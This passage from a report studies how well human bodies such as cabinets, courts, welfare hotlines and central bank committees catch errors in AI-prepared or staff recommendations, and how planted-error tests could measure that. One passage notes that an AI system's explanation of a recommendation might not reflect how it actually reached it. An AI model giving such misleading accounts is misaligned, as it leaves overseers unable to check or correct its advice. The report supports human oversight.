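Simple voting could produce the first result even if nobody defers to anyone else. In an invented example, each of five ministers independently accepts 90% of sound proposals and catches 30% of flawed ones. If the cabinet decides by majority, it accepts 99% of sound proposals but catches only 16% of flawed ones, because ministers who spot a flaw are often outvoted. If any one minister could block a proposal, the cabinet would catch 83% of flawed proposals but also reject 41% of sound ones.

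Discussion may do better than either rule, because a minister who finds a real mistake can show it to the others. This works best for flaws that are obvious once someone points them out, such as arithmetic errors. A doubtful assumption about economic growth is harder to prove wrong, and a minister who questions it may fail to persuade the others if the AI's rationale is fluent.

The example also assumes that the ministers make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same AI briefing, they may all miss the same thing. Five votes in favour would then be little better evidence than one, although the ministers might find their agreement reassuring. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports a related finding by MIT researchers that people can make worse decisions with AI when they mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

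One possible remedy is to assign a devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups a language model that argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately. A cabinet could easily try this, but it would need to check whether the second model objected just as fluently to sound proposals.

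The evidence on groups is thinner than the evidence on individuals. These groups were formed for an experiment, with no prime minister in the chair, no party discipline and no departmental interests to defend. Those features could make a cabinet more deferential, but a minister whose department stands to lose money has a much stronger reason to look for errors than the participants did.

### Why the results differ

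An experiment's results depend heavily on how much of the advice is wrong. Reviewers who follow most advice will seem to have poor judgment if all of it is wrong and good judgment if 93% of it is right. The share of wrong advice also affects whether a reviewer improves on the AI, because in a yes-or-no decision every override either corrects an error or creates one. If the AI is wrong 7% of the time and a reviewer overrides 5% of its correct recommendations, the reviewer must catch more than 66% of the errors to improve on the AI alone. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error will make the results worse unless they override about 1% or less of the correct advice.

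The review in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* found that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone, and this arithmetic helps to explain why. The law students with AI were slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, though the differences could be due to chance. Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, but a cabinet might accept several needless refusals to stop one disastrous policy, since it can reconsider a good proposal it rejected the next month.

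Experience in the subject does not reliably keep people from accepting bad AI advice. The consultants, recruiters and bankers were all professionals, and Wright describes the Harvard study's evaluators as experienced. Someone can know how to assess a job applicant without knowing where an AI's assessment tends to fail. The law students were new to debt cases, but their training covered the requirements they had to check.

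Higher stakes improve review only if they reward what the review is meant to achieve. Paying the quiz participants for accuracy made them more careful, but paying Chan's lenders based on loan repayment made them avoid information about discrimination. Ministers have far more at stake than either group, but they may gain more from speed, loyalty or a popular announcement than from finding a mistake in a forecast.

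Most of the experiments lasted a single session, and attention may decline when the work becomes routine. In the advertising study, one reviewer worked both with and without AI findings. Without them, the reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20, and the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the reviewer's marking rate did not decline. This result comes from one person, and the AI may have sustained the number of marks but not the reviewer's attention. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which should give a better idea of whether reviewers still open the citations after several hundred cases.

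## Tests with planted and accidental errors

Known errors are the most direct test of a reviewer, because testers can measure how often the reviewer catches them without waiting for outcomes. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. For public officials, the closest evidence comes from accidental errors.

### False threats in airport luggage

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. These images are usually added to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

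Scores on fake threats predict performance on real ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fakes. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

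Some of the fake images were probably too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible artefact or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of a threat. A policy test would have the same problem if the planted sentence were clumsier than the AI-written text around it.

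Planted threats also make targets less rare, which matters because people often miss rare things. In a laboratory result cited by *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found that when targets are rare, people remain about as able to tell them from harmless items but want more evidence before reporting one. A minister who nearly always receives sound proposals might similarly notice an odd figure and assume that somebody can explain it.

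Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they mostly heard that "nothing there" was correct. Feedback on planted targets seems to help, though. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for two rare letters. In the last of their four experiments, planting extra targets raised detection from 69% to 74%. Most of the gain came from the letter they planted more often, for which detection rose from 71% to 79%. The change for the other letter, from 67% to 70%, could be due to chance. Similarly, a cabinet tested only with planted arithmetic errors might get better at catching those errors but not other kinds.

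Planting errors is better established as a way to measure review than to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms as well as detection.

Workload also affects error detection. In a four-month airport study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to an hour without a break. Their detection declined over the session only when they were processing bags quickly. Anyone testing a cabinet should therefore record how crowded the agenda was and where the planted item appeared on it.

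### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes read zeros in place of a family's actual records and displayed the wrong score.

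In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly given that label. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgment, because after the visits that followed, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores and for 15% of the others.

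Staff had good information independent of the tool. They heard the caller, could look up the county's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The study is also limited as a test because many of the errors were small and because a correct score doesn't settle the correct decision, since a family with a low score may still need a visit.

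The staff also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault behind them. A cabinet could similarly reject several odd recommendations without learning that its AI system was using broken data. Such a fault would be easier to find if the cabinet recorded its reasons for refusals and had someone look for patterns in them.

### Porto Alegre's unanimous vote

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously approved a ChatGPT-written bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. According to The Independent, councilman Ramiro Rosário put the text before his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from. NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023) reports that several committees had also approved the bill, and Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved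 a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the mayor signed it. Rosário revealed its origin six days after it took effect.

This does not prove that the approval was a rubber stamp, because Rosário had not planted a flaw. He had deliberately chosen a boring proposal that he expected to pass easily, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, so a council that read every word might well have approved it too.

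A council's approval of an adequate bill reveals little about whether the council is a rubber stamp. As a rough illustration, suppose a council is equally likely to be careful or a rubber stamp. A careful council would approve 95% of adequate bills and 20% of seriously flawed ones, while a rubber stamp would approve everything. Approving one adequate bill would raise the probability that the council is a rubber stamp from 50% to only 51%, while approving one seriously flawed bill would raise it to 83%.

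The vote does show that a bill can pass through committees, a full council and a mayor's office without anyone revealing that an AI wrote it. Rosário said that his colleagues would not have voted on the bill if he had disclosed its origin. If so, disclosure would have changed the outcome for a reason unrelated to the bill's merits. A tester should therefore describe the origin of sound and flawed proposals in the same way, so that reviewers react to the content rather than the stated origin.

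### Two withdrawn court orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing AI-generated errors. An intern had used ChatGPT for Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case, and a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, according to the AI Incident Database. Wingate's order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The judges withdrew the orders after litigants pointed out the errors, as the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports.

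According to FedScoop, both judges said that the drafts went onto the public docket before anyone reviewed them. If so, the orders are little evidence of how well the judges catch errors in drafts they do read. Wingate wrote that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. A reader of the published order could not have known that this draft had skipped that process. The litigants found the problems because they knew the case and had a strong reason to look.

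These cases can't provide a catch rate, because nobody counted the AI errors that judges' staff caught before publication, and errors that no litigant noticed would not be on record either.

Wingate now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every cited case attached to the final draft. Neals has banned clerks and interns from drafting with AI and added several levels of review. The ban alone may not achieve much, since the intern had already broken a law school policy against using AI (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) describes guidance that recommends independently verifying everything AI produces. A court could check whether staff do this by planting a nonexistent case in an internal draft and removing it before publication.

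### Designing a test for a policy body

For a policy test, the tester takes a sound proposal and adds one flaw that people with opposite priorities would all want corrected. The examples below are invented changes to a proposal to subsidise rural buses.

| Type of flaw | Example | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The proposal puts the share of villages without a bus at 40%, but the official survey found 14% | The survey |
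| Missing option | It leaves out shared taxis, which the ministry costed last year and found cheaper | Knowledge of the ministry's earlier work |
| Costs that do not add up | The listed costs total 64 million, but the summary gives 46 million | Only the proposal |
| Conflict with the mandate | It funds routes that the law reserves for city councils | The statute |

A body that catches the wrong total but misses the false fact is probably reading carefully without enough independent information. If it also misses the total, more briefings may not help, because nobody is checking the information it already has.

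To set the difficulty, the tester can give the altered proposals to experienced officials outside the body and allow them plenty of time. A flaw that none of them finds is probably too hard for a fair test, and one that they all find within a minute will show little about how carefully someone read the proposal. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. The officials' results also provide a benchmark. If they catch 75% of the flaws and the cabinet catches 20%, the cabinet can't reasonably blame the difficulty of the test. Each flaw should also be serious enough to affect the decision, because ministers may be right not to spend time looking for misprints.

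The test also needs unaltered proposals, to measure the false refusal rate. The airport study could not measure false alarms because the system recorded only the total number of bags screeners rejected, many of them for good reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

Where the tester plants the flaw determines whom the test covers. Planting it in the AI system's first draft tests the officials and ministers together, while adding it to the final version, after officials have finished, tests only the ministers.

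Someone outside both the drafting team and the cabinet, perhaps the state auditor, should keep the answer key. Before the meeting, the auditor prepares a sealed and dated document recording the flaw, the correct text and what will count as catching the flaw. This prevents the auditor from changing the standard later and the drafters from passing off a real mistake as a planted one. The auditor should separately record any refusal for an unrelated reason, since it doesn't show that anyone noticed the flaw.

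The flaw must also be removed before the decision takes effect. One safeguard is to make no approval binding during the test period until the auditor confirms that the text contains no planted flaw. If the auditor is unavailable, the decision is postponed. When the cabinet approves a flawed proposal, the auditor reveals the flaw before the meeting ends and the ministers vote again on the correct version. Everyone who received the flawed version should get the correction the same day, because a minister might otherwise repeat a false figure in an interview. Emergency decisions should be exempt.

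### What 20 planted errors can show

A body that reviews 20 planted errors and catches none could still have a true catch rate above zero. If it catches each error with probability c, it misses all 20 with probability (1 − c)²⁰. This equals 5% when c = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A body with a higher catch rate would miss all 20 less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at most about 14%.

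| Planted errors, none caught | Highest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The result applies only to the mix of errors in the test. If the 20 errors were five of each type in the earlier table, the limit for each type alone would be 45%. Partial success is also hard to interpret, because a body that caught 10 of the 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

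A cabinet that considers 40 AI-prepared proposals a year could perhaps tolerate planted errors in four of them. At that rate, testing 20 flawed proposals would take five years, by which time the ministers and the AI system would probably have changed. Running the tests in committees or asking ministers to read old proposals separately would produce results faster, but would not show how the full cabinet behaves in a real meeting. Testing ten ministers on the same flawed proposal would also provide less information than testing ten different flaws.

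These numbers are much too small for ranking individual ministers. The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that a score needed about 100 fake threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, and they recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they use, a score based on 20 fake threats would have a reliability of about 0.3.

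### Deception, trust and alertness

Planting an error means deliberately giving false information to people who make public decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised trial of wrong scores at the child-welfare hotline would not be ethically feasible. A wrong score there could leave a child in danger that same day. Most policies take effect some time after approval, which gives the auditor time to remove a planted flaw. When a policy would take effect immediately, testers should use old or fictional proposals.

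Consent also makes the deception easier to justify. Airport screeners know that the system tests them, but not which bags contain a fake threat. A cabinet could similarly vote to accept up to four planted errors a year and announce this publicly. The officials who prepare the proposals should also know about the arrangement, because the planted errors will appear in their work.

The test could still damage trust. Ministers who miss an error may feel their staff set a trap for them, and a minister who finds a genuine mistake may assume it was planted and not report it. Publishing results only for the whole body and having an outside auditor plant the errors would each reduce the embarrassment. Testing does not have to be unpopular. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said fake threats made their work more engaging.

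Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat. Ministers could make the same mistake when the auditor confirms that a text has no planted flaw, so the auditor should also say clearly that they have not checked the rest.

Ministers who know about a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so a poor result is stronger evidence against them than a good result is in their favour. Testing continuously and unpredictably reduces this problem, because they would have to be alert all the time to be ready for every test. They may still learn to check only for the kinds of flaws that testers plant. An auditor could find out by leaving out one type of flaw for a year and then introducing it without warning. If ministers catch far fewer of those flaws than equally difficult ones of the familiar types, their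 earlier scores mostly reflected practice at the test.

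## Central bank committees and staff recommendations

Central banks are the closest well-documented parallel to a cabinet that approves AI-made policy. Expert staff use models to forecast the economy, senior officials usually propose an interest rate, and a committee decides. Unlike bail rulings, these are policy decisions. The banks also keep papers, minutes and sometimes word-for-word transcripts, so researchers can often find out years later what a committee received and what its members said about it.

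### The Reserve Bank of Australia from 2016 to 2019

Until 2025, a nine-member board set Australia's main interest rate, the cash rate. Its members were the Governor and Deputy Governor of the Reserve Bank, the head of the Treasury, and six outsiders from fields such as business and academia. They met 11 times a year, for a little under four hours each time. The bank's executive, meaning the Governor and the most senior staff, sent them papers on the Friday before each Tuesday meeting, usually with a recommendation. The Board decided by broad agreement and did not record individual votes.

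In 2022 the Australian government asked three outside experts to review the Reserve Bank of Australia. According to their report, *An RBA fit for the future* (2023), the Board never went against the executive's recommendation between 2016 and 2019. Underlying inflation averaged 1.6% in those years, below the target of 2% to 3%. The Board lowered the cash rate to 1.5% in 2016, left it there for a record 30 meetings in a row, and then cut it to 0.75% between June and October 2019. The panel cites a model-based estimate by Isaac Gross and Andrew Leigh that the lost employment was equivalent to about 270,000 people being out of work for a year.

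The Board met 11 times a year, so it approved about 44 recommendations in this period. Thirty of them were to leave the rate where it was and rested on much the same strategy, so together they are closer to one test of the Board's judgment than to 30 independent ones.

Whether the recommendations were wrong is also debatable. Many other central banks and private forecasters expected inflation to rise faster than it did, so the disappointing result is weak evidence of careless review. The bank's own forecasts are more informative, because they showed inflation reaching the bottom of the target range at best and unemployment staying above the level the bank thought was sustainable. Members could see from their papers that the recommended rate would probably miss both goals. The executive accepted this mainly because cheaper loans might encourage households to take on more debt, which could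 make a later downturn worse. Some economists thought this was a poor trade-off, but it was a choice between priorities rather than a clear error.

The panel mainly criticized how the Board examined the strategy. In mid-2017 members received a detailed briefing on the arguments for and against it, including an assessment by an overseas expert. The briefing cited research that found the costs of using interest rates in this way exceeded the benefits. The panel found little sign that the Board seriously reconsidered the strategy over the next two years, even though inflation stayed below target. Most of the papers in that period described new data and the economic outlook. They rarely set out the costs and benefits of a different policy or reported staff disagreement. For example, some staff disputed the argument that further cuts would damage public confidence. The panel left open whether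 the executive had chosen not to present alternatives or the Board had not asked for them.

The Board could thus refuse a recommendation, and at least once it had good information about why it might. It was less able to examine recommendations. Members generally had no access to staff below the most senior level and spent a day or two a month on the job, compared with the equivalent of three days a week for outside members of the Bank of England's committee.

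During the pandemic, Board members also lacked information. In November 2020 the Board approved a programme of government bond purchases without receiving or requesting a sufficiently detailed analysis of its costs, benefits and financial risks. In mid-2021 senior staff discussed options for ending the yield target, which held down the interest rate on certain government bonds, but nobody told the Board about them. An override rate would not detect this kind of problem, because the Board can't approve or reject an option it never sees.

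### The Review's evidence and the Governor's reply

The panel consulted 137 people, including current and former Board members, and obtained nearly 500 supporting documents from the bank, many of them confidential. It also commissioned a survey that 982 current and 107 former staff completed. The Board papers showed what members had received, and members described in interviews how they understood their job. Some saw themselves as a source of up-to-date news about the economy, some as an informed second opinion, and some as a "pub test" of how the public would see a decision, a role a member could perform very well without ever questioning a forecast.

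In the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Transcript of Question & Answer Session Reserve Bank Review*, Governor Philip Lowe disagreed with the panel's account of the Board. He said the idea that its members meekly accepted his recommendations was "very far from the reality". He described nine deeply engaged people who probed and challenged him, and said that he sometimes spoke last. He also pointed out that the panel had never sat in the boardroom.

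Both accounts could be accurate. Members may have asked hard questions and been satisfied with the answers. Their objections at one meeting may also have changed what the executive recommended at the next, in which case their influence would never show up as a rejected recommendation. Lowe had an interest in defending a process he led, but he had attended the meetings, while the panel relied on documents and recollections. To settle the question, an auditor would need to compare the objections members raised with the executive's later recommendations, which is difficult because the Board didn't even record who agreed.

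A more critical Board might not have achieved much better results, even if the panel was right about the process. Lowe argued that a different structure would have made only a marginal difference, since other advanced economies also had low inflation before the pandemic and high inflation after it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Australia with a different Board, so the case for the panel's recommendations rests mostly on its evidence about papers, time and expertise.

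### The reforms of 2025 and the votes since then

The Reserve Bank of Australia made some changes before the new legislation. In a 2023 speech, *The Reserve Bank Review and Monetary Policy*, Lowe announced that from 2024 the Board would hold eight longer meetings a year, usually over two days, and that members could attend a staff meeting beforehand. On 1 March 2025 a new Monetary Policy Board took over interest rates. According to a progress report the Bank published that December, briefings now include alternative paths for policy and a summary of staff discussions. The new Board also publishes how many members voted each way, without naming them.

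The reforms barely changed the formal authority of the Reserve Bank's Board members, because six of the old Board's nine members were already outsiders and the law already let a majority decide. Even so, when the government endorsed the proposals, The Canberra Times reported that outside members would be able to outvote the leaders of the Reserve Bank and Treasury, and quoted an economist who called this "a radical change". The reforms were mostly an attempt to increase members' real authority by giving them more time, better information and a visible way to disagree.

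The Board began publishing its votes in July 2025, as Kane reported for The Adviser, a site for mortgage brokers. The first published vote was 6–3 to leave the rate unchanged. The next month, members voted unanimously to cut it by a quarter of a percentage point, and the Governor confirmed that they had discussed only a cut of that size, according to MNI, a financial news service. A unanimous vote is less informative when members discussed only one size of cut than when they chose from several, especially if the executive decided which size to discuss.

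The Reserve Bank of Australia's Board voted unanimously again in June 2026 to keep the rate at 4.35%, according to MacroBusiness' *RBA delivers a 'hawkish hold' on rates* (2026). In November the Board raised the rate to 4.85%, according to its *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* (2026), this time by a vote of 6–3. MacroBusiness' *RBA done?* (2026) called this the first split "in some time". The three dissenters were concerned about employment and the delayed effects of earlier increases, while the majority thought inflation was still more likely to be too high, according to EconoTimes' *Australia's Central Bank Minutes Show 6-3 Split on Rate Increase* (2026).

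The split votes show that members are willing to dissent, at least anonymously. Only two of the nine members come from the bank's executive, so at least one of the three dissenters in November must have come from outside it. But the votes don't show whether the Board has ever rejected a recommendation, because the bank does not announce what the executive recommended. The bank will release the Board papers after seven years (the panel had suggested five), so the public won't see the advice behind the November 2026 decision until 2033.

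The votes also can't show whether the reforms increased disagreement, because the old Board's record would have described even a 6–3 split in 2018 as a collective decision. The membership has also changed. Renée Fry-McKibbin, one of the Review's three authors, is listed as a member in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025) for July. Any rise in disagreement could come from new members as much as from new procedures.

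### Hidden disagreement at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, used transcripts of 268 of its meetings from 1966 to 1990 to find out what members wanted before they voted. The typical transcript was 80 to 100 pages long and covered about 18 participants, including some who could speak but not vote. At least two research assistants read each transcript, and the researchers then made the final decisions about which interest rate each participant preferred and why. They stopped at 1990 because the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to release transcripts led members to dissent less often and express fewer controversial views.

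All the participants received the same staff forecasts and, typically, a staff document with three policy options. Howes and colleagues tested whether members disagreed mainly because some cared more about inflation and others about unemployment, by estimating how each member's preferred rate responded to the staff's forecasts. These estimates explained very little of the disagreement within meetings, whereas the reasons that members gave explained far more. Members particularly disagreed about what a change in interest rates would do. For example, two members might see the same forecast of 6% inflation, but one supports an increase because they think higher rates would mainly slow price rises, while the other opposes it because they think higher rates would mainly reduce employment.

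This is quite good evidence of independent thinking, because a committee that had just adopted its staff's view would not have disagreed so much about how the economy works. But the final decision moved almost one for one with the rate change the Chair wanted. Other members' preferences had a much smaller effect, even those of members whom colleagues often cited in the discussion.

Howes and colleagues interpret this as evidence of the Chair's power, which fits other research on the committee. However, a Chair who had asked colleagues for their views beforehand might propose whatever most of them would accept, so the decision would match the Chair's stated preference even if the other members had largely determined it. As with judges and risk scores, separating agreement from influence requires knowing what the Chair wanted before talking to anyone. Lowe sometimes spoke last, which is ambiguous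 for the same reason. Members could speak before hearing the Governor's view, but the Governor could also adjust to theirs.

Members rarely dissented formally, even when they wanted something quite different from what the committee chose. The identity of the Chair predicted dissent better than the size of the disagreement did. After members dissented, the committee's later decisions reflected their preferences less than before, and less still after each further dissent. Howes and colleagues think the committee may have been punishing dissenters. Alternatively, members whose views were drifting away from everyone else's may have both dissented more and persuaded less.

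Under either explanation, counting dissents understates disagreement, possibly by a lot. Suppose 4 of a committee's 12 voters would prefer a lower rate, but each dissents only one time in ten. If they decide independently, the vote will be unanimous about two times in three. Ministers who expect to lose influence by objecting to an AI system's proposal would have the same reason to keep quiet, which strengthens the case for recording their provisional choices before the meeting.

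Dissent seems to have become easier since then, so the disadvantage of dissenting that Howes and colleagues found may be smaller today. In July 2025 two Federal Reserve governors voted against keeping rates unchanged, and one of them explained her vote publicly two days later. Derby (2025) reported in *Fed policy decision generates most governor dissents since 1993* that this was the most governors to dissent at one meeting in just over three decades. Nunes reports in *The Vote Is the Statement* that three members dissented in July 2026 because they wanted a rate increase.

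A dissent can also appeal to people outside the committee. President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates when the two governors voted for a cut in 2025. Bowman (2025), in *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle W. Bowman*, gave economic reasons, including slower growth and inflation much closer to target excluding the temporary effects of tariffs. Those reasons may well have been decisive, but we can't tell from a vote count whether a member examined the forecast or wanted to please a president. Other economists can at least check the published reasons.

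### Whether committees improve on their staff

A committee can disagree with its staff and make the result worse. In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), Christina and David Romer compared the staff's forecasts with those of the Federal Open Market Committee from 1979 to 2001. Members could see the staff's figures before they settled their own. The Romers looked for the combination of the two forecasts that best predicted what happened:

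outcome = a + (b × staff forecast) + (c × committee forecast)

If members were adding useful information, c should be clearly above zero, but it was close to zero for inflation and unemployment. For example, if the staff expected 3% inflation and the committee expected 2.5%, the best prediction was still about 3%. The Romers also found some evidence that the committee acted on its differences with the staff, so the weaker forecasts may have affected policy.

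Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent replied in *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012) that the committee might be describing a bad case on purpose, to protect the economy in case the staff's model was wrong. Such forecasts would be less accurate on average but could still lead to sensible policy. This is a reasonable way to use a committee, but it makes the committee hard to criticise, because almost any inaccurate forecast could be defended as caution. The committee and the staff were also not always forecasting quite the same thing, because each member's forecast assumed the policy that the member thought was right, while the staff's forecast used a common assumption.

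The Romers' result suggests that a committee shouldn't get much credit just for changing its staff's numbers. The same would apply to ministers who adjusted an AI system's growth forecast by half a point. They might contribute more by deciding how much unemployment to risk, or by asking what would happen if the forecast was badly wrong. A test that scored only their predictions would miss both contributions.

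In a rare case, the Czech National Bank's board openly departed from its staff's model. The bank publishes the staff's forecast and the interest rate path it implies. In August 2022, Czech inflation was above 17% and the forecast's main scenario implied further rate rises, but the board voted 5–2 to keep its main rate at 7%. Outsiders could compare the advice with the decision almost immediately, without waiting seven years for the papers.

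The board did reject the staff's advice, but it may not have based that decision on an examination of the forecast. The new Governor, Aleš Michl, had said in May, before the staff produced the August forecast, that he would propose keeping rates stable at his first meeting. Three new members had also joined the board in July. If a majority would have voted to hold rates regardless of the forecast, the refusal depended no more on the quality of the advice than a rubber-stamp approval would. Michl might still have had sound reasons for distrusting the model in general.

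The board kept the rate at 7% until December 2023, and inflation was back near the 2% target early in 2024, but this doesn't show whether the board was right. Inflation might have fallen sooner with a higher rate, though perhaps with more job losses. The bank had also bought koruna to support the currency, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of holding the rate steady.

### AI in central banks and the limits of the parallel

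Central banks mostly describe using AI for work that comes before a recommendation, such as summarising text, processing data and short-term forecasting. The Reserve Bank of Australia's Governor, Michele Bullock, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy. The bank wrote in its progress report that data science techniques have helped it summarise what firms report about economic conditions. No major central bank appears to have given an AI system the job of recommending its interest rate.

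Even this early work can affect the decision. In 2022 the Reserve Bank cited conversations with firms as early evidence that wages were rising faster, and used it to justify a policy change. If software had summarised those conversations and given too much weight to a few industries, the mistake could have carried through to the forecast, the recommendation and the vote. Board members would have had trouble noticing it unless they had spoken to firms themselves or somebody checked the summary against the original notes.

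A Board member who doubts a forecast can ask the economist who made it what she tried first and why she abandoned it. An AI system that recommended policy could also answer questions, at any hour, but its explanation might not accurately describe how it arrived at the recommendation. Ministers would need records of the data, instructions and earlier drafts to check what it told them.

Staff also disagree among themselves, and a committee can learn from the disagreement if someone reports it. An AI devil's advocate is only a partial substitute, because an argument produced on request is weaker evidence of a problem than an objection from an economist who has studied the data and thinks her colleagues are wrong. Using several AI advisers may not help if they all rely on the same model and sources, and it is unclear from published descriptions of the UAE Cabinet's Advisor whether its specialised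 advisers do.

Career concerns give economists a reason to be careful, since a series of bad forecasts may damage their standing, but also a reason to stay quiet if they worry that contradicting the Governor will hurt their chances of promotion. The Reserve Bank's progress report acknowledges that more work is needed before all staff feel safe to speak up. An AI system has no career to protect, so officials could instruct it to present the strongest objections to every proposal, including those the Prime Minister favours. But those officials do have careers, and could just as easily tell it to leave the objections out.

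Cabinets would also find it harder to review recommendations than interest-rate committees do. An interest-rate committee returns to much the same question every few weeks, usually chooses among moves of a quarter or half a percentage point, and regularly sees new inflation figures, so its members can gradually learn where the staff's forecasts often go wrong. A cabinet may consider a pension reform one week and a rule on driverless vehicles the next, so its members would have little chance to learn from one how far to trust the AI system on the other.

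## Judging deliberation from minutes, votes, time and edits

Few bodies keep transcripts as full as the Federal Reserve's, but most leave some record of how they decided, such as minutes, log-in times, successive drafts and written reasons. An auditor can collect these without running an experiment or planting an error. The auditor can use them more reliably to rule out a review than to confirm one, and members can fake most of them once they know the records are being used to judge them.

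### Scoring what members say

In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) built the Discourse Quality Index to measure how close a debate comes to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal, in which people justify their positions, listen to each other and may change their minds. Coders check each speech for a demand, which is a proposal about what to do or not do. If they find one, they score the speech in seven categories.

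| Category | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts them off | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two reasons, each properly linked to a demand |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups | 2: the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
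| Respect for other speakers' demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a fixed position | 2: offers a compromise on the matter under discussion |

Suppose a cabinet is discussing the invented bus subsidy again, in the version whose summary gives a lower cost than its own list. The transport minister wants to approve it because buses would get people to jobs, which would raise employment, and to clinics, which would catch illness earlier. Those are two complete reasons, so she scores 3 for justification. The finance minister calls the point about jobs a good one but suggests funding half the routes first, because a trial would show how many people use them. He scores 2 for justification, 3 for respect for counterarguments and 2 for constructive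 politics. The farming minister wants to approve the proposal but gives no reason, which scores 0 for justification. The education minister asks why the summary gives a lower cost than the list, and her question gets no score because it makes no demand.

The education minister's question is the only remark that shows anybody checked the figures. An auditor using the index on a ratifying body should therefore count questions separately, especially those that refer to a particular figure or passage.

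The index also does not measure sincerity, which coders cannot observe, or the substance of the arguments. A speech with two well-linked reasons gets full marks for justification even if both reasons rest on a false figure. In the 1998 House of Commons debate that Steenbergen and colleagues used as their test, a minister earned the top score for respect for counterarguments by saying that an objection about pension funding "raises an important issue" and that a review was consulting actuaries. She may well have been sincere, but a speaker could learn to give such answers without meaning them.

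Two of the researchers separately scored the 56 relevant speeches in that debate and agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgments. Agreement was easy on points where every speech got the same score, and without those points they agreed on about 87%. They agreed least often, 73% of the time, on how well speakers justified their demands, which is probably what an auditor would most want to know.

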